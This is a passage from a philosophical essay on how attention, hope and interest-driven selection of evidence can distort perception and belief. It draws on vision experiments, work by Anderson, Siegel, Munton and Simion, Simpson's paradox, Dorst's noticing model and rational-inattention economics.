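In a very simplified form, the response is A × c / (A × c + s), where c is the patch's contrast, A is the boost from attention (1 if there is none), and s is a constant. If A is 1.375, a patch of 16 percent contrast produces the same response as an unattended patch of 22 percent, because 1.375 × 16 is 22. Later stages then could not distinguish extra attention from extra contrast. Recordings from single neurons make this plausible. Wu, in *Shaking up the mind's ground floor*, notes that making a stimulus more intense can raise a neuron's response in the same way as attending to it.

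This simplified formula can't be the whole explanation. It implies that attention multiplies apparent contrast by the same factor at every level, but in Carrasco's results the factor falls from about 1.7 for a patch of 3.5 percent contrast to about 1.3 for one of 22 percent. And no such boost would make a 60 percent patch look weaker. The full model is more flexible, and according to *Deconstructing Interocular Suppression*, it correctly predicts how people's performance changes when they attend to a wider or narrower area.

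Division also helps explain how an object can have almost no effect on a neuron's response. When two objects lie in the region a neuron covers, its response is often a weighted average of its responses to each object alone. Lee and Maunsell (2009), in *A Normalization Model of Attentional Modulation of Single Unit Responses*, proposed that attention raises the attended object's weight. Suppose a fig alone makes a neuron fire 50 times a second, and a leaf alone makes it fire 10 times. With equal weights, the two together produce 30. If attention to the fig triples its weight, the response is (3 × 50 + 10) / 4, or 40. If attention triples the leaf's weight instead, the response is 20.

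Wu describes recordings from monkeys that had to look at whichever of two pictures matched one they had seen earlier. About a tenth of a second after the pictures appeared, a neuron's response was between its responses to each picture alone. By the time the monkey moved its eyes, the response was close to the neuron's response to the chosen picture alone. So the same operation that changes the strength of one object's signal can nearly remove another's, and leaving something out may not be sharply distinct in the brain from changing how the rest appears.

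In Carrasco's experiments, a flashing dot rather than a desire directed attention. But Wu argues that people's intentions also direct attention, and that the visual system uses information about their goals. He cites Alfred Yarbus, who tracked viewers' eyes as they looked at a painting of a family. Their eyes followed one path when he asked them to remember what the family was wearing, and another when he asked how long the father had been away. The forager's search for figs could therefore change how vivid the figs look, although these experiments didn't test that.

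### Is the altered appearance an error?

In "Veridicality and representationism", a section of *The Puzzle of Perceptual Precision* (2015), the philosopher Ned Block accepts that attention changes appearances but denies that this makes them illusory. His main example is another of Carrasco's findings, in which a small gap in the side of a square looks larger when people attend to it. An attended gap that spans 0.20 degrees of the visual field looks the same size as a less attended gap that spans 0.23 degrees.

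If only one way of seeing a gap is accurate, there must be some level of attention at which people see it as it is, but Block can find no principled reason to pick one. Even full attention to the gap, the obvious candidate, may distort it, as a magnifying glass makes details easier to see by making them look bigger than they are. Block quotes the neuroscientist Stefan Treue, who thinks attention brings out the details that matter to an animal, even if this makes its picture of what reaches the senses less faithful. Block thinks a person might adopt either view because it was useful, but that neither has a better claim to be true. He therefore assumes that attended and unattended perception can both be accurate.

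Block argues that asking people to estimate a patch's contrast in percent, and checking whether they do better with attention, would not settle the matter, because their errors are far larger than the effect of attention. Even if attention did help, it might have improved their inferences and not their perception. He also points out that attention varies constantly. If accurate perception required a fixed amount of attention, everything a person saw while talking on the phone would be an illusion, because the call leaves less attention for anything in view.

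Chris Hill and Sebastian Watzl think there is an optimal level of attention, and that perception at any other level involves some illusion. As Block reports it, Watzl's reason is that perception has the function of representing the world accurately, while attention has the function of making those representations usable, and these functions normally conflict. On this view, perception would be most accurate if a person attended to nothing, or to everything equally. Block objects that a perceptual state can count as accurate or inaccurate only if there is a history of accurate perception behind it. Presumably he means that no animal has ever attended to everything equally, so on Watzl's view there could be no such history.

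That objection depends on a particular theory of how perceptions come to represent anything, and Watzl could say that a history of nearly accurate perception is enough. In Carrasco's experiments, people compared the patches correctly when the dot was at the center and neither patch got more attention. They could have seen both patches accurately, which would support Watzl, or equal attention could have made them misperceive both by the same amount.

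Block's argument is more convincing for a single patch than for a pair. If a patch of 22 percent contrast and a patch of 28 percent look equal to someone, that person is getting something wrong. Block grants that attending to one side distorts the comparison and denies only that anyone can say which patch is responsible. But if both patches look as if they have the same exact contrast, at least one of them looks different from how it is, even if nobody can tell which. Both appearances could be accurate only if they were inexact, for example if each patch looked only as if its contrast were somewhere between 20 and 30 percent.

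So attention can produce a false appearance, at least in comparisons. Unlike the forager's error, this one doesn't come from drawing a conclusion from too few facts. *Modeling attention and binding in the brain through bidirectional recurrent gating* reports the same mistake in an artificial neural network with a form of attention. The network compared a test patch with a standard patch whose contrast was 0.10 on the paper's scale. It treated the two as equal when the test patch had a contrast of 0.09 if the cue was at the test patch, and 0.11 if the cue was at the standard.

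Block's main target is representationism, the view that what an experience is like depends entirely on what it represents. If attention changes how a gap looks, and the experience is accurate both before and after, a representationist has to explain what changed. Yoonhee Jung, in *Beyond Veridicality* (2026), tries to explain the change by questioning whether accuracy is the only standard. She borrows Wu's view that attention is selection for action, as when a person selects a glass of wine from everything on the table in order to grasp it. Jung proposes that what an experience represents depends partly on such goals, as well as on the conditions under which it would be accurate. On this view, experiences of an attended and an unattended patch can differ in what they represent without either being an illusion.

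This doesn't fit Carrasco's experiment very well, because the observers' goal was to find the patch with more contrast and the dot made them worse at it. A reader's comment on Jung's article raises a broader problem by asking why, if goals help determine what an experience represents, we should call it representation at all and not just a reorganization that supports useful action. Jung could answer that the experience still represents the patch's contrast, and that goals only add emphasis, which isn't false, as underlining does to a word. But emphasis alone doesn't explain why people gave wrong answers when asked about contrast.

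### Seeing what one hopes to see

Nobody in Carrasco's experiments had a reason to want one patch to look stronger. When people do want to see something, they may see it differently, or they may only be more willing to say they see it. An experiment designed to separate these possibilities had thirty people judge pictures in a brain scanner, most of which blended a face with an indoor or outdoor scene. They earned 10 cents each time they correctly said whether the face or the scene was stronger.

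Before each picture appeared, a supposed teammate or opponent bet 40 cents on what it would be. Participants won 40 cents if a teammate's bet was right and lost 40 cents if it was wrong, and the reverse held for an opponent's bet. So they had a reason to hope for a face when a teammate bet on "face", and for a scene when an opponent bet on "face". Only the actual picture decided the bet, so participants could gain nothing by reporting the picture they hoped for.

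They leaned toward it anyway. They answered "scene" more often when a teammate had bet on a scene and less often when an opponent had, so reading the word "scene" can't by itself explain the result. Participants with the strongest bias tended to earn the least.

The experimenters analyzed the answers with a drift diffusion model, which treats a decision as a point moving along a line between "face" and "scene". The point starts somewhere between the two ends, and noisy evidence from the picture moves it back and forth until it reaches one of them, which is the answer. In this model, hope could shift the starting point toward the hoped-for answer, so that a person needs less evidence to give it. This is a response bias. Hope could also change the drift, the average speed and direction of the movement, so that evidence for the hoped-for answer builds up faster. The experimenters interpret this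 change as a perceptual bias.

Both biases lead to more hopeful answers, but they affect timing differently. A bias in the starting point matters most when people answer quickly, while a bias in the drift keeps adding up until they decide. The experimenters could therefore compare the models using response times as well as answers. On their measure of fit, where lower is better, a model with neither bias scored 12,735. Adding a bias in the starting point lowered the score to 12,619. Adding one in the drift instead lowered it to 12,546, and adding both lowered it only slightly further, to 12,535, so the drift accounts for most of the improvement.

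A change in the drift doesn't prove that the picture looked different, because a person might just become increasingly inclined to answer "face" while she is deciding. The experimenters therefore trained a program to tell from activity in visual areas of the brain whether someone was looking at a face or a scene. When participants hoped for a scene, this activity was slightly more like the activity that scenes produce. Participants whose visual activity was more biased also gave more biased answers, with a correlation of 0.69. The bias in visual activity was associated with the bias in the drift, while activity in the nucleus accumbens, a region involved in anticipating rewards, was associated with the bias in the starting point. On trials where people gave the hoped-for answer, activity in the nucleus accumbens was higher even before the picture appeared. *A neurocomputational account of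 motivated seeing*, a review of this research, also concludes that motivation biases both perception and action, through different systems in the brain.

This is good evidence that hope affects visual processing, but weaker evidence that it changes how things look. Activity typical of seeing a face might also increase when someone imagines a face or searches for one. Brain regions that direct attention were also more active when people gave the answer they hoped for. Someone hoping for a face may have looked for eyes and a mouth and found them, since nearly every picture contained a face. She would then resemble Siegel's searcher, who saw each red square correctly and was wrong only about the picture as a whole. If she answered "face" when the scene was stronger, she was wrong, but the experiment doesn't show whether the picture looked more like a face to her or whether she saw it correctly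 and misjudged it.

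## How true statements can add up to a false picture

A book can leave its readers in the same position as Siegel's searcher even if every sentence in it is true. In the 1990s the philosophers Susan Haack and Elizabeth Anderson disagreed about whether a concern for truth is enough to explain what is wrong with such a book.

Haack was criticizing feminist philosophers who thought political values could help justify a scientific theory. She argued that inquiry aims at significant truth, since nobody wants just any truths, but that only evidence that a theory is true can justify it. A theory's usefulness to a good cause is not evidence that it is true. Haack concluded that values may influence which subjects scientists study, but not which theories they accept.

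Anderson replied in *Knowledge, Human Interests, and Objectivity in Feminist Epistemology* (1995). She agreed that wanting a claim to be true is no evidence for it, but she thought Haack's premises were hard to reconcile. If inquiry aims at significant truth, checking whether each statement in a theory is true isn't enough. Historians and scientists usually try to represent a subject as a whole, and a set of truths can misrepresent it by leaving out significant ones. Which truths are significant depends on what people want to know, and so partly on their values. For Anderson, values therefore affect whether a theory is acceptable, even though they can't make any statement in it true.

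Her example is a book about the part Jews played in the Atlantic slave trade. Even if every case in it is accurate, someone who reads one after another will naturally conclude that Jews were prominent in the trade. But the book leaves out how many people took part altogether and what share of them were Jewish. That share was very small, so a reader who learns these base rates gets the opposite impression.

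By Anderson's test, a set of truths is complete for a question if adding the remaining relevant truths would not change the answer. The cases in the book are complete for the question of whether any Jews took part in the slave trade, but not for whether they dominated it.

### A surgeon's record

To illustrate the definition, suppose two surgeons, Adler and Baker, have each performed the same operation 4,000 times. Adler has lost 280 patients, or 7 percent, and Baker has lost 200, or 5 percent. An insurer wants to know how many deaths to expect if both surgeons go on treating the same mix of patients. The insurer needs only these totals, because learning why each patient needed the operation would not change the estimate.

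A man who needs a routine operation has a different question, which is whether Adler or Baker would be safer for him. The totals suggest Baker. But the hospital also recorded which operations were emergencies:

| | Adler | Baker |
|---|---|---|
| Routine operations | 10 deaths in 1,000 (1%) | 60 deaths in 3,000 (2%) |
| Emergencies | 270 deaths in 3,000 (9%) | 140 deaths in 1,000 (14%) |
| All operations | 280 deaths in 4,000 (7%) | 200 deaths in 4,000 (5%) |

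Adler did better with both kinds of patient. Her overall death rate is higher only because three-quarters of her operations were emergencies, compared with a quarter of Baker's. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox. The totals are accurate and sufficient for the insurer's question, but the man would choose the wrong surgeon if he relied on them.

At least, they do if the table contains everything relevant. Suppose the hospital also looks up the ages of the routine patients. Adler had 900 patients under sixty, of whom 6 died, and 100 older ones, of whom 4 died. Baker had 600 younger patients, of whom 3 died, and 2,400 older ones, of whom 57 died. Baker now has the lower death rate in both age groups, so the answer changes back to Baker. If nothing else matters, the totals were complete for the man's question after all, because adding all the other facts gives the same answer.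 But if he had chosen Baker because of the totals, he would have been right only by luck.

Requiring that no selection from the remaining truths would change the answer would exclude such luck, but it would make the definition too strict. Hardly any set of truths would count as complete, because someone can almost always find a few misleading facts, such as the names of three healthy young people who died under Baker's care.

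If Baker really is safer for this man, then "Baker is safer for this man" is itself one of the relevant truths, and adding it would correct any wrong answer. So a set of truths that is complete for a question is just one that already leads to the right answer. This makes the definition less useful as a test, because a person would need to know what she is missing to apply it. But it does make clear that missing facts matter when the facts a person has lead her to a wrong answer or to none.

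A statistician who saw only the totals would say she couldn't tell which surgeon was safer for a routine patient. Her information is incomplete, but she hasn't made a mistake. The man has the same information, but if he concludes from it that Baker is safer, he may be wrong.

### Choosing convenient questions

Completeness depends on the question, but people can't always escape criticism by choosing their questions carefully. Suppose the hospital publishes only the totals. When Adler complains, the director replies that he was only answering which surgeon had the lower overall death rate. New York's transit spokesman defended his map in a similar way. But if the director knows that patients will use the figures to choose a surgeon, he can't reasonably ask people to judge the figures by his question alone. Similarly, if the forager steps without looking, she can't excuse herself by saying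 she never asked about snakes.

People can also avoid a question because they suspect they won't like the answer. Saint-Croix (2024), in *The Epistemology of Attention*, describes sitting beside a worn blanket that she refuses to look at closely. She is fairly sure she would find a loose stitch or a coffee stain and keep noticing it afterward. She thinks self-deception is often like this. People turn their attention elsewhere before they find out, so they needn't talk themselves out of something they know.

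Saint-Croix has no false belief about the blanket, since she knows that it probably has flaws. Her other example, the New Year's resolution, is more worrying. People manage to make another resolution by not thinking about what happened to the last few. If they are sincere, they presumably expect to keep it, but their past failures are good evidence that they won't. Ignoring those failures protects a belief that is probably false.

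It is harder to say what is wrong with someone who ignores a subject and never relies on any belief about it, though one could say that she is missing something important. Watzl, in *The Ethics of Attention*, takes seriously the idea that some facts merit attention whether or not a person is interested in them, and points to how earnestly people argue about which books and histories everyone should know. Siegel, in *Salience principles for democracy*, is more doubtful. She notes that fire departments are important, but there seems to be no general rational pressure to pay attention to them. The examples she found convincing always involved journalism, so she turned to that instead. This makes sense, because journalists take on the job of answering other people's questions, whereas the forager has no such job and no one depends on her for information about the mosses.

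Sometimes a question goes unanswered although nobody has avoided it. Gardiner, in *Attunement*, imagines that many scientists study a pattern of heart disease typical of men and very few study the pattern typical of women. Each scientist may have good reasons to specialize, and each paper may be correct. But a doctor who treats women would find the literature incomplete for her purposes, and if she assumed that the findings about men applied to her patients, she could easily form false beliefs about them. Anderson's argument is persuasive here, because checking only whether the papers are true would not reveal what is missing. Seeing the gap requires a judgment about whose health matters.

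### Where the falsehood lies

Haack's defenders have a good reply to Anderson. They can say that someone in each of these cases does believe something false, but that the false belief isn't stated on the page. Readers of the book about the slave trade assume that its cases are representative. The man who needs an operation assumes that the two surgeons treated similar patients. These assumptions are ordinary beliefs, which people should hold only if they have evidence for them. So justification can concern truth alone, provided that people remember to apply it to their assumptions.

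The reply seems right about where the falsehood is. A list of true statements can't logically imply anything false, so a false conclusion needs at least one false assumption or a bad inference. But much of Anderson's argument still holds. A reviewer who checked the book's statements one at a time would find nothing wrong with it. She would have to consider which question readers will bring to the book and what they will assume when they answer it to see the problem. Authors who arrange their facts to suggest a conclusion are also responsible for the assumption that leads readers to it, even if they never state that assumption.

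Siegel questions whether the false assumption must be a separate step after seeing. When someone sees three pens on a table cluttered with papers, her experience leaves open whether there are more pens underneath. But when she sees three eggs in a carton and the other spaces empty, she seems simply to see that there are only three eggs. Siegel calls this feature of experience "phenomenal that's-allness". She thinks a search can end the same way. The searcher finds several red squares, keeps looking, finds nothing else, and the picture no longer seems to contain any places where another red thing might be.

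If Siegel is right, the searcher's experience already presents the red squares as all the red things there are. Her experience is then false as a whole, even though she sees each square accurately. This may explain why people so rarely notice that they are assuming they have seen everything. Someone who has looked until she felt finished has no obvious reason to ask whether she missed anything, as she might when reading a printed list.

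Siegel also considers a searcher who has no hopes about red squares and misses the other red shapes by chance. This searcher ends up with the same false belief, so the hope can't be what makes the belief false. Siegel asks whether the hopeful searcher's belief is as reasonable as the unlucky one's. According to evidentialism, a rational belief is one that fits the evidence a person has, so people with the same evidence have equally good reasons for their beliefs. The two beliefs may therefore seem equally reasonable, because both women saw the same squares and the experimenter had told both that their earlier searches were complete.

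Siegel thinks an evidentialist can still treat the two searchers differently. She counts the whole search, including the sense of having found everything, as one long experience, and argues that an experience shaped by hope gives less support to a belief. An evidentialist who accepts this can say that the hopeful searcher has weaker evidence.

That way of counting evidence is controversial, because neither searcher could tell whose evidence was the weaker kind. The hopeful searcher is more worrying for a simpler reason. Over a hundred pictures, an unlucky searcher would miss squares about as often as other shapes, but the hopeful searcher would keep missing the shapes that count against her hope and would become increasingly confident that red things are square.

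### Attention without omission

The way someone arranges facts can also mislead, even when none are missing. Ella Whiteley, in *Salience Perspectives*, asks readers to imagine two newspaper articles with the same information under different headlines. Gardiner describes a news site that reports crimes accurately and gives the correct proportions committed by immigrants and by everyone else. But its editors put the crimes by immigrants at the top of the page in larger type.

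The reports on this site are complete enough for visitors to work out what share of crimes immigrants commit. But Gardiner thinks that people who constantly see stories about violent crime by immigrants will probably overestimate how common it is. She also describes "document dumping", in which an organization that must release damaging information includes it in a mass of other material, so that it is available but few people will find it.

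In *12 Angry Men*, a 1957 film that Saint-Croix discusses, a jury has all the facts it needs to judge whether a witness is telling the truth, but doesn't see what they imply. The witness, an old man, testifies that he heard the accused threaten the victim and then heard the body fall a second later. A woman across the street testifies that she saw the killing through the last two cars of a passing train. One juror points out that the train takes ten seconds to go by, so it must have been roaring past the old man's window at the moment of the threat, and he couldn't have heard it. The other jurors had known all of this but believed the old man because they hadn't thought about the relevant facts together.

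So completeness has to apply to the facts a person uses when she answers a question, rather than to all the facts she could recall if reminded.

Gardiner's example of search results is less clear. She imagines that a search for "Guantánamo Bay" puts vacation hotels above the detention center. She says that search results aren't presented as accurate or inaccurate, only as ordered by relevance or likely value to the person searching. But a ranking by relevance can be wrong. If hardly anyone who types those words wants a hotel, the ranking is false in the way a subway map is false when it puts a station on the wrong line. A ranking by the price of advertisements would not be false in this way if users knew that price determined the order.

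### Attention without false belief

Gardiner goes further and argues that attention can be faulty even when it leads to no false belief. She calls the relevant virtue "attunement", which means paying attention to the right things, in the right way, at the right time. Two people could agree about every fact, with the same confidence, and still be politically polarized because one mostly thinks about crime and the other about poverty. Their disagreement would be hard to measure or resolve, since neither would have said anything the other denies.

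Jessie Munton (2021), in *Prejudice as the misattribution of salience*, applies a similar idea to individuals. She describes Margaret, whose beliefs about Muslims are all true and rationally formed, but who often thinks of the unfavorable ones and almost never of the favorable ones. Munton calls the pattern that makes some information easier to reach than other information a "salience structure". On her account, a person is prejudiced against a group when her salience structure is unduly organized around that group, even if all the information in it is accurate. She regards this as both a moral fault and an epistemic one, meaning a fault in how someone handles information and evidence. Unfavorable facts about Muslims aren't generally more relevant to what Margaret is trying to find out, so she has no good reason to keep thinking of them first.

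This resembles Clara's view of her neighbor, except that Clara never noticed his good qualities, while Margaret knows the good things and doesn't think of them. Munton stipulates only that Margaret's present beliefs are true and rational, and it is doubtful that her beliefs will all stay true as she forms new ones. Suppose a new Muslim colleague asks to borrow her car. She has to judge quickly whether he will look after it, and the facts that come to mind are mostly unfavorable. Unless she stops to recall the others, she will probably trust him less than she should.

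Margaret might always correct herself before reaching a conclusion. Her picture of Muslims would then never contain anything false, and we could object only that thinking fairly takes her so much effort. Most people with her habits of attention presumably don't make that effort.

### Is faulty attention only a moral or practical fault?

Many philosophers accept that Margaret is at fault, but would call the fault moral or practical. Simion quotes two of them in *Epistemic Oughts of Attention*. Richard Feldman grants that a person is sometimes better off looking for new evidence, but he thinks this depends on her options and what she cares about, so it isn't strictly an epistemic matter. Ernest Sosa puts such questions in "intellectual ethics", which he separates from the theory of knowledge.

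Simion also reconstructs an argument by Stewart Cohen. People can attend to only a few things at a time, while their evidence supports far more beliefs than they could ever consider. Nobody has a duty to do what they can't. So people can't have a duty to believe everything their evidence supports, and Cohen concludes that they have duties only about the propositions they are attending to. Before he mentioned having a sister, his readers had no view about whether he had one, and they weren't irrational for that.

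Simion objects with a case in which inattention preserves a false belief. Anna, an expert on infectious diseases, tells her colleague George that she has the flu. George doesn't take women's medical opinions seriously, so he doesn't attend to what she says and goes on believing that she is healthy. If he had listened and then dismissed her because she was a woman, everyone would agree that his belief was unjustified. Simion argues that being too prejudiced even to listen can't make his belief any more justified. She thinks this is true even if he can't control his prejudice, so she rejects the assumption that people only have a duty to do what they can.

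Simion agrees with Cohen that nobody has to attend to everything, but she thinks people should take in the evidence most readily available to them, up to the limits of what they can process. A mind that fails to do this is malfunctioning, as lungs are when they fail to take in oxygen from normal air. Matt McGrath raised the worry that George could meet this requirement by filling his mind with math problems or the colors in the room. Simion replies that this would excuse him only if those facts were more available to him than Anna's words. If he were so absorbed in writing a philosophy paper that he didn't hear her, he might be rude, but his belief would still be justified.

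A problem with this answer is that prejudice may itself make some evidence less available. If George has learned to tune women out, Anna's words may be harder for him to take in than the color of the walls. Simion has to say that absorption in a paper can excuse him for missing evidence by making it unavailable, but that prejudice can't. That seems plausible, but ease of access alone doesn't explain the difference.

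She also compares two women who believe climate change is a hoax and change the channel whenever it comes up. One has spent her life in a remote village, where people who had always proved reliable told her not to trust scientists or the media. The other lives in a large city and has plenty of evidence that she should listen to experts. Simion thinks only the villager's belief is justified. But both are equally wrong about the climate, so an account of when inattention is excusable can't also explain when it leads to error.

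Poor attention may also deprive someone of knowledge without giving her a false belief. In a case that Watzl discusses, a doctor glances at an X-ray and correctly decides that her patient doesn't have cancer. A careful look would have shown her a lump, and she would then have lost her justification for thinking that he was healthy. One might say that she doesn't know he is healthy, because she didn't attend properly to the X-ray.

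Gardiner and Simion both think whether a belief is justified depends only on evidence and other factors that bear on its truth. Simion argues that ignoring available evidence can make a belief unjustified, while Gardiner focuses on cases where a person's attention is at fault but their belief isn't. In one of her cases, Wayne keeps asking whether his firm's secretary is stealing money, although he has no evidence and may well believe she is innocent. Gardiner thinks he can wrong the secretary through this attention, even though his belief about her isn't at fault. She still counts attention as part of epistemology because she thinks the subject should cover habits of mind as well as beliefs.

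Siegel offers another reply to the skeptics in her chapter "Selection Effects". Her central case, as Saint-Croix reports it, is a hiring committee with an unjustified prejudice against some applicants. The prejudice draws the committee's attention to these applicants' weaknesses, and the evidence it collects does support rejecting them. In Saint-Croix's account, Siegel holds that epistemic norms apply to a pattern of attention when it "inherits" an outlook they already apply to. The committee's prejudice is irrational, so its pattern of attention is too. Zachary Irving has objected that this standard clashes with another one about when people should explore.

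Siegel's standard doesn't obviously apply to someone whose desires direct her attention. The forager's hunger isn't irrational, so her attention can't inherit any irrationality from it, though she may still be wrong about the nests. She would fail the standard only if a hope or desire could be irrational in the way the committee's prejudice is.

Saint-Croix's own argument covers more cases, because it doesn't depend on where a pattern of attention comes from. She starts from the usual evidentialist view that people should follow the evidence because it gives them their best chance of having accurate beliefs. If someone attends only to sources they expect to support what they would like to believe, they can follow their evidence perfectly and still have little chance of being accurate. Anyone who values evidence for the sake of accuracy therefore has the same reason to care about attention.

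Feldman could answer that this gives Margaret a reason to look elsewhere only if she cares about being accurate, which would make the reason practical. The dispute is therefore partly about how to use the word "epistemic", but it is also substantive, because the way of attending that is best for forming true beliefs may not be best for other purposes. In *Priority and prejudice*, her book on salience, Munton (2025) accepts that epistemically ideal salience structures can have practical drawbacks, and thinks that a just society would keep those drawbacks small. If Munton is right, Margaret could have practical reasons to attend in one way and reasons of accuracy to attend in another.

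## When interest-guided choice of evidence biases belief

A forager who inspects only fig trees also lets her desires determine what evidence she gets, but she finds that some figs are ripe and some aren't. She doesn't become more and more confident of what she hopes, as Siegel's hopeful searcher does. Probability theory explains the difference.

Bayesian updating is a rule for revising degrees of belief, or credences. A person starts with a prior probability for a claim. When she learns something, she replaces the prior with the posterior, the claim's probability given what she has learned.

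### Choosing the question

Suppose the forager thinks there is a 40 percent chance that the tree over the ridge has ripe fruit. She can listen for monkeys, which she believes call from 90 percent of ripe trees and 40 percent of unripe ones. She therefore puts the chance of hearing them at 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.4, or 60 percent. If she hears them, her credence that the fruit is ripe rises to 0.36 / 0.60, or 60 percent. If she doesn't, it falls to 0.04 / 0.40, or 10 percent. The average of these two credences, weighted by the chance of each outcome, is 0.6 × 60 + 0.4 × 10, or 40 percent, the same as her initial credence.

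The same thing happens with any other numbers. Let H be a claim, and let E1 to En be the possible answers to a question, exactly one of which is true. Then:

average posterior = P(E1) × P(H | E1) + … + P(En) × P(H | En)

= P(H and E1) + … + P(H and En)

= P(H)

The second line follows from the definition of conditional probability, and the third from the fact that the answers cover every possibility without overlapping.

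The forager may badly want the fruit to be ripe, and she may listen for monkeys instead of looking for droppings because she thinks she is more likely to get good news that way. The average of her possible later beliefs, weighted by their probability, is still 40 percent, as it is for every question she could ask. This holds even if she lets each answer decide what she asks next, because her whole plan then amounts to one question with more possible answers. Her desires determine what she learns about, but she can't expect them to move her belief in the direction she would like.

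The average is calculated with the forager's own probabilities. If monkeys call equally often from ripe and unripe trees, their calls will mislead her. But that is because she is wrong about what the calls mean, and she would make the same mistake even if she didn't care about figs.

### Noticing aggression

The philosopher Kevin Dorst describes a model in which people learn only truths, update on them by Bayes's rule, and still drift in a predictable direction. In it, Professor Polder's comments are aggressive half the time and, independently, insightful half the time. His listeners know this, but they can't take in everything about a comment, so they notice the answer to only one question about each. His critics notice aggression whenever it occurs. When a comment isn't aggressive, they notice only whether it is insightful.

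| Polder's comment | What a critic notices | Her credence that it was aggressive | Her credence if she knows her habit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aggressive and insightful | It was aggressive | 100% | 100% |
| Aggressive, not insightful | It was aggressive | 100% | 100% |
| Calm and insightful | It was insightful | 50% | 0% |
| Calm, not insightful | It was not insightful | 50% | 0% |
| Average | | 75% | 50% |

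When a critic notices that a calm comment was insightful, she learns nothing about whether it was aggressive, because the two are independent, so her credence that it was aggressive stays at 50 percent. Since her credence rises to 100 percent for every aggressive comment and never falls for a calm one, her average credence rises to 75 percent. After a hundred comments, the average critic estimates that about 75 were aggressive, when about 50 were. She is also badly calibrated, because every comment she gives a 50 percent chance of being aggressive was calm.

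The average-posterior result doesn't apply to her because the question she asks about a comment depends on what the comment was like. She can learn that it was aggressive, insightful or not insightful, and these answers overlap, since every aggressive comment is also either insightful or not. The forager's two answers, monkeys or no monkeys, can't both be true.

Polder's fans have the opposite habit: they always notice when a comment is insightful, and they notice whether it is aggressive only when it isn't insightful. After the same hundred comments, the average fan thinks that about 75 were insightful and 50 aggressive. In Dorst's simulation, a typical critic ended up more than 99 percent confident that over 55 of the comments were aggressive, while a typical fan gave this a chance of about 10 percent.

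Nobody is as consistent as these critics, so Dorst also considers a weaker habit. When a comment is aggressive, 90 percent of the time the critic asks whether it was aggressive, and otherwise she asks only whether it was insightful. When a comment is calm, she asks each question half the time. Her average credence that a comment was aggressive is 0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × 50, or 95 percent, for aggressive comments, and 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 50, or 25 percent, for calm ones. Half the comments are of each kind, so her overall average is 60 percent.

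The bias comes from the difference between 90 percent and 50 percent. If she checked for aggression 70 percent of the time whether or not there was any, she would miss plenty of it, but her average would stay at 50 percent.

### What the critic can infer from not noticing

A critic who knew that she always notices aggression could infer that a comment was calm when she noticed no aggression in it. For every calm comment, her credence that it was aggressive would fall to zero, as in the last column of the table, and her average credence would return to 50 percent.

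The same repair works for the weaker habit. Out of a hundred comments, about fifty are aggressive, and she fails to check five of those and 25 of the fifty calm ones. Five of the thirty unchecked comments are therefore aggressive, so if she knows her habit, she should give each of them a one in six chance of being aggressive instead of 50 percent. Her credences then add up to 45 for the comments she found to be aggressive, 0 for the 25 she found to be calm, and 5 for the thirty she didn't check, so the average is again 50 percent.

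She makes this correction without learning anything more about what Polder said. She adds a fact about herself, that she noticed his insight and didn't notice any aggression. The uncorrected critic also had this fact, but she updated only on "the comment was insightful".

Selection doesn't bias a person's beliefs if it is independent of the content she selects, or if she knows how it depends on that content and takes this into account. Someone who looks at her phone during a random half of Polder's comments knows less about him than someone who listens throughout. But she can leave her credence that each missed comment was aggressive at 50 percent, and about half of them will have been.

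Statisticians have a similar condition for when they can ignore the process that caused gaps in their data, which Donald Rubin set out in *Inference and Missing Data* (1976). Suppose some people leave a survey question about their income blank. If men skip it more often than women, but otherwise at random, a statistician who knows everyone's sex can estimate the missing incomes from the answers of others of the same sex. If people skip it because they earn a lot, she can't, because the gaps depend on the missing incomes themselves. Rubin called data "missing at random" when, given the observed values, the chance of the gaps doesn't depend on the missing ones. The statistician can then ignore the process behind the gaps, provided it gives no other information about what she is estimating.

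Rubin's condition is looser than complete independence because it lets selection depend on what the person has already observed, so the forager can safely choose her next question based on her last answer. The critic can't ignore her own selection, because whether she checks for aggression depends on whether there was any, and she doesn't observe this when she doesn't check.

### Rational inattention

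Economists have a model of an agent whose interests decide what she attends to and whose beliefs nevertheless stay calibrated. It began with Christopher Sims (2003), in *Implications of rational inattention*, who studied people whose actions can depend on what they observe only through a channel of limited capacity. Matějka and McKay, in *Rational Inattention to Discrete Choices* (2015), applied the idea to choices between a few options. Their agent can investigate anything in as much detail as she likes, but she has to pay for what she learns. She chooses what to learn so as to maximize

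expected payoff − λ × (uncertainty before − expected uncertainty after)

Matějka and McKay measure uncertainty by entropy, which is zero when a person is certain and highest when every possibility is equally likely. They measure information by the reduction in entropy, which they point out is proportional to the average number of well-chosen yes-or-no questions a person would need to ask. *Estimating a Rational Inattention Discrete Choice Model* (2026) describes λ as the payoff a person gives up for each unit of information.

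One of their examples is a traveler choosing between a train, whose speed she knows, and two buses, each of which may be fast or slow. If she knows that the buses travel at the same speed, she can ignore one. If she knows that exactly one is fast, and that a fast bus beats the train, she should devote all her attention to finding out which. If no bus could beat the train, she needn't learn anything about the buses.

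A simple version of another standard example, an employer deciding whether to hire an applicant, shows how much such an agent leaves unknown. Suppose half of all applicants are good and half are bad. Hiring a good one is worth 0.5 more than leaving the job empty, and hiring a bad one is worth 0.5 less. If λ is 0.25 (with entropy in natural logarithms), her options include these:

| What the employer does | Expected gain | Cost of information | Net |
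|---|---|---|---|
| Learns nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Learns enough to be right 88% of the time | 0.19 | 0.08 | 0.11 |
| Learns everything | 0.25 | 0.17 | 0.08 |

Matějka and McKay's formula implies that she should hire a good applicant with odds of e^(0.5/λ) to 1, which here is about 7.4 to 1. Under this strategy, the best one for her, she is right 88 percent of the time. She knows that she will make mistakes, and she could avoid them all, but that would take more attention than it is worth. Yet when she hires someone, she is 88 percent confident that the applicant is good, and 88 percent of the people she hires are. When she rejects someone, she thinks there is a 12 percent chance that the applicant was good, and she is right about that too. Her two posteriors average to the 50 percent she started with.

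Matějka and McKay guarantee calibration by assumption, since they allow only ways of gathering information whose posteriors average back to the prior. Their model therefore shows that an agent can choose evidence to serve its interests and still be calibrated, but it can't show that people who do so are calibrated.

The agent's attention can even depend on the content of the evidence, as the critic's does. Maćkowiak, Matějka and Wiederholt (2021), in *Rational Inattention*, imagine someone who reads her bank balance more closely if it starts with a minus sign, because an overdraft would cost her fees. Like the critic who knows her own habit, she isn't biased by this, because she knows what she would have seen if the balance had been negative.

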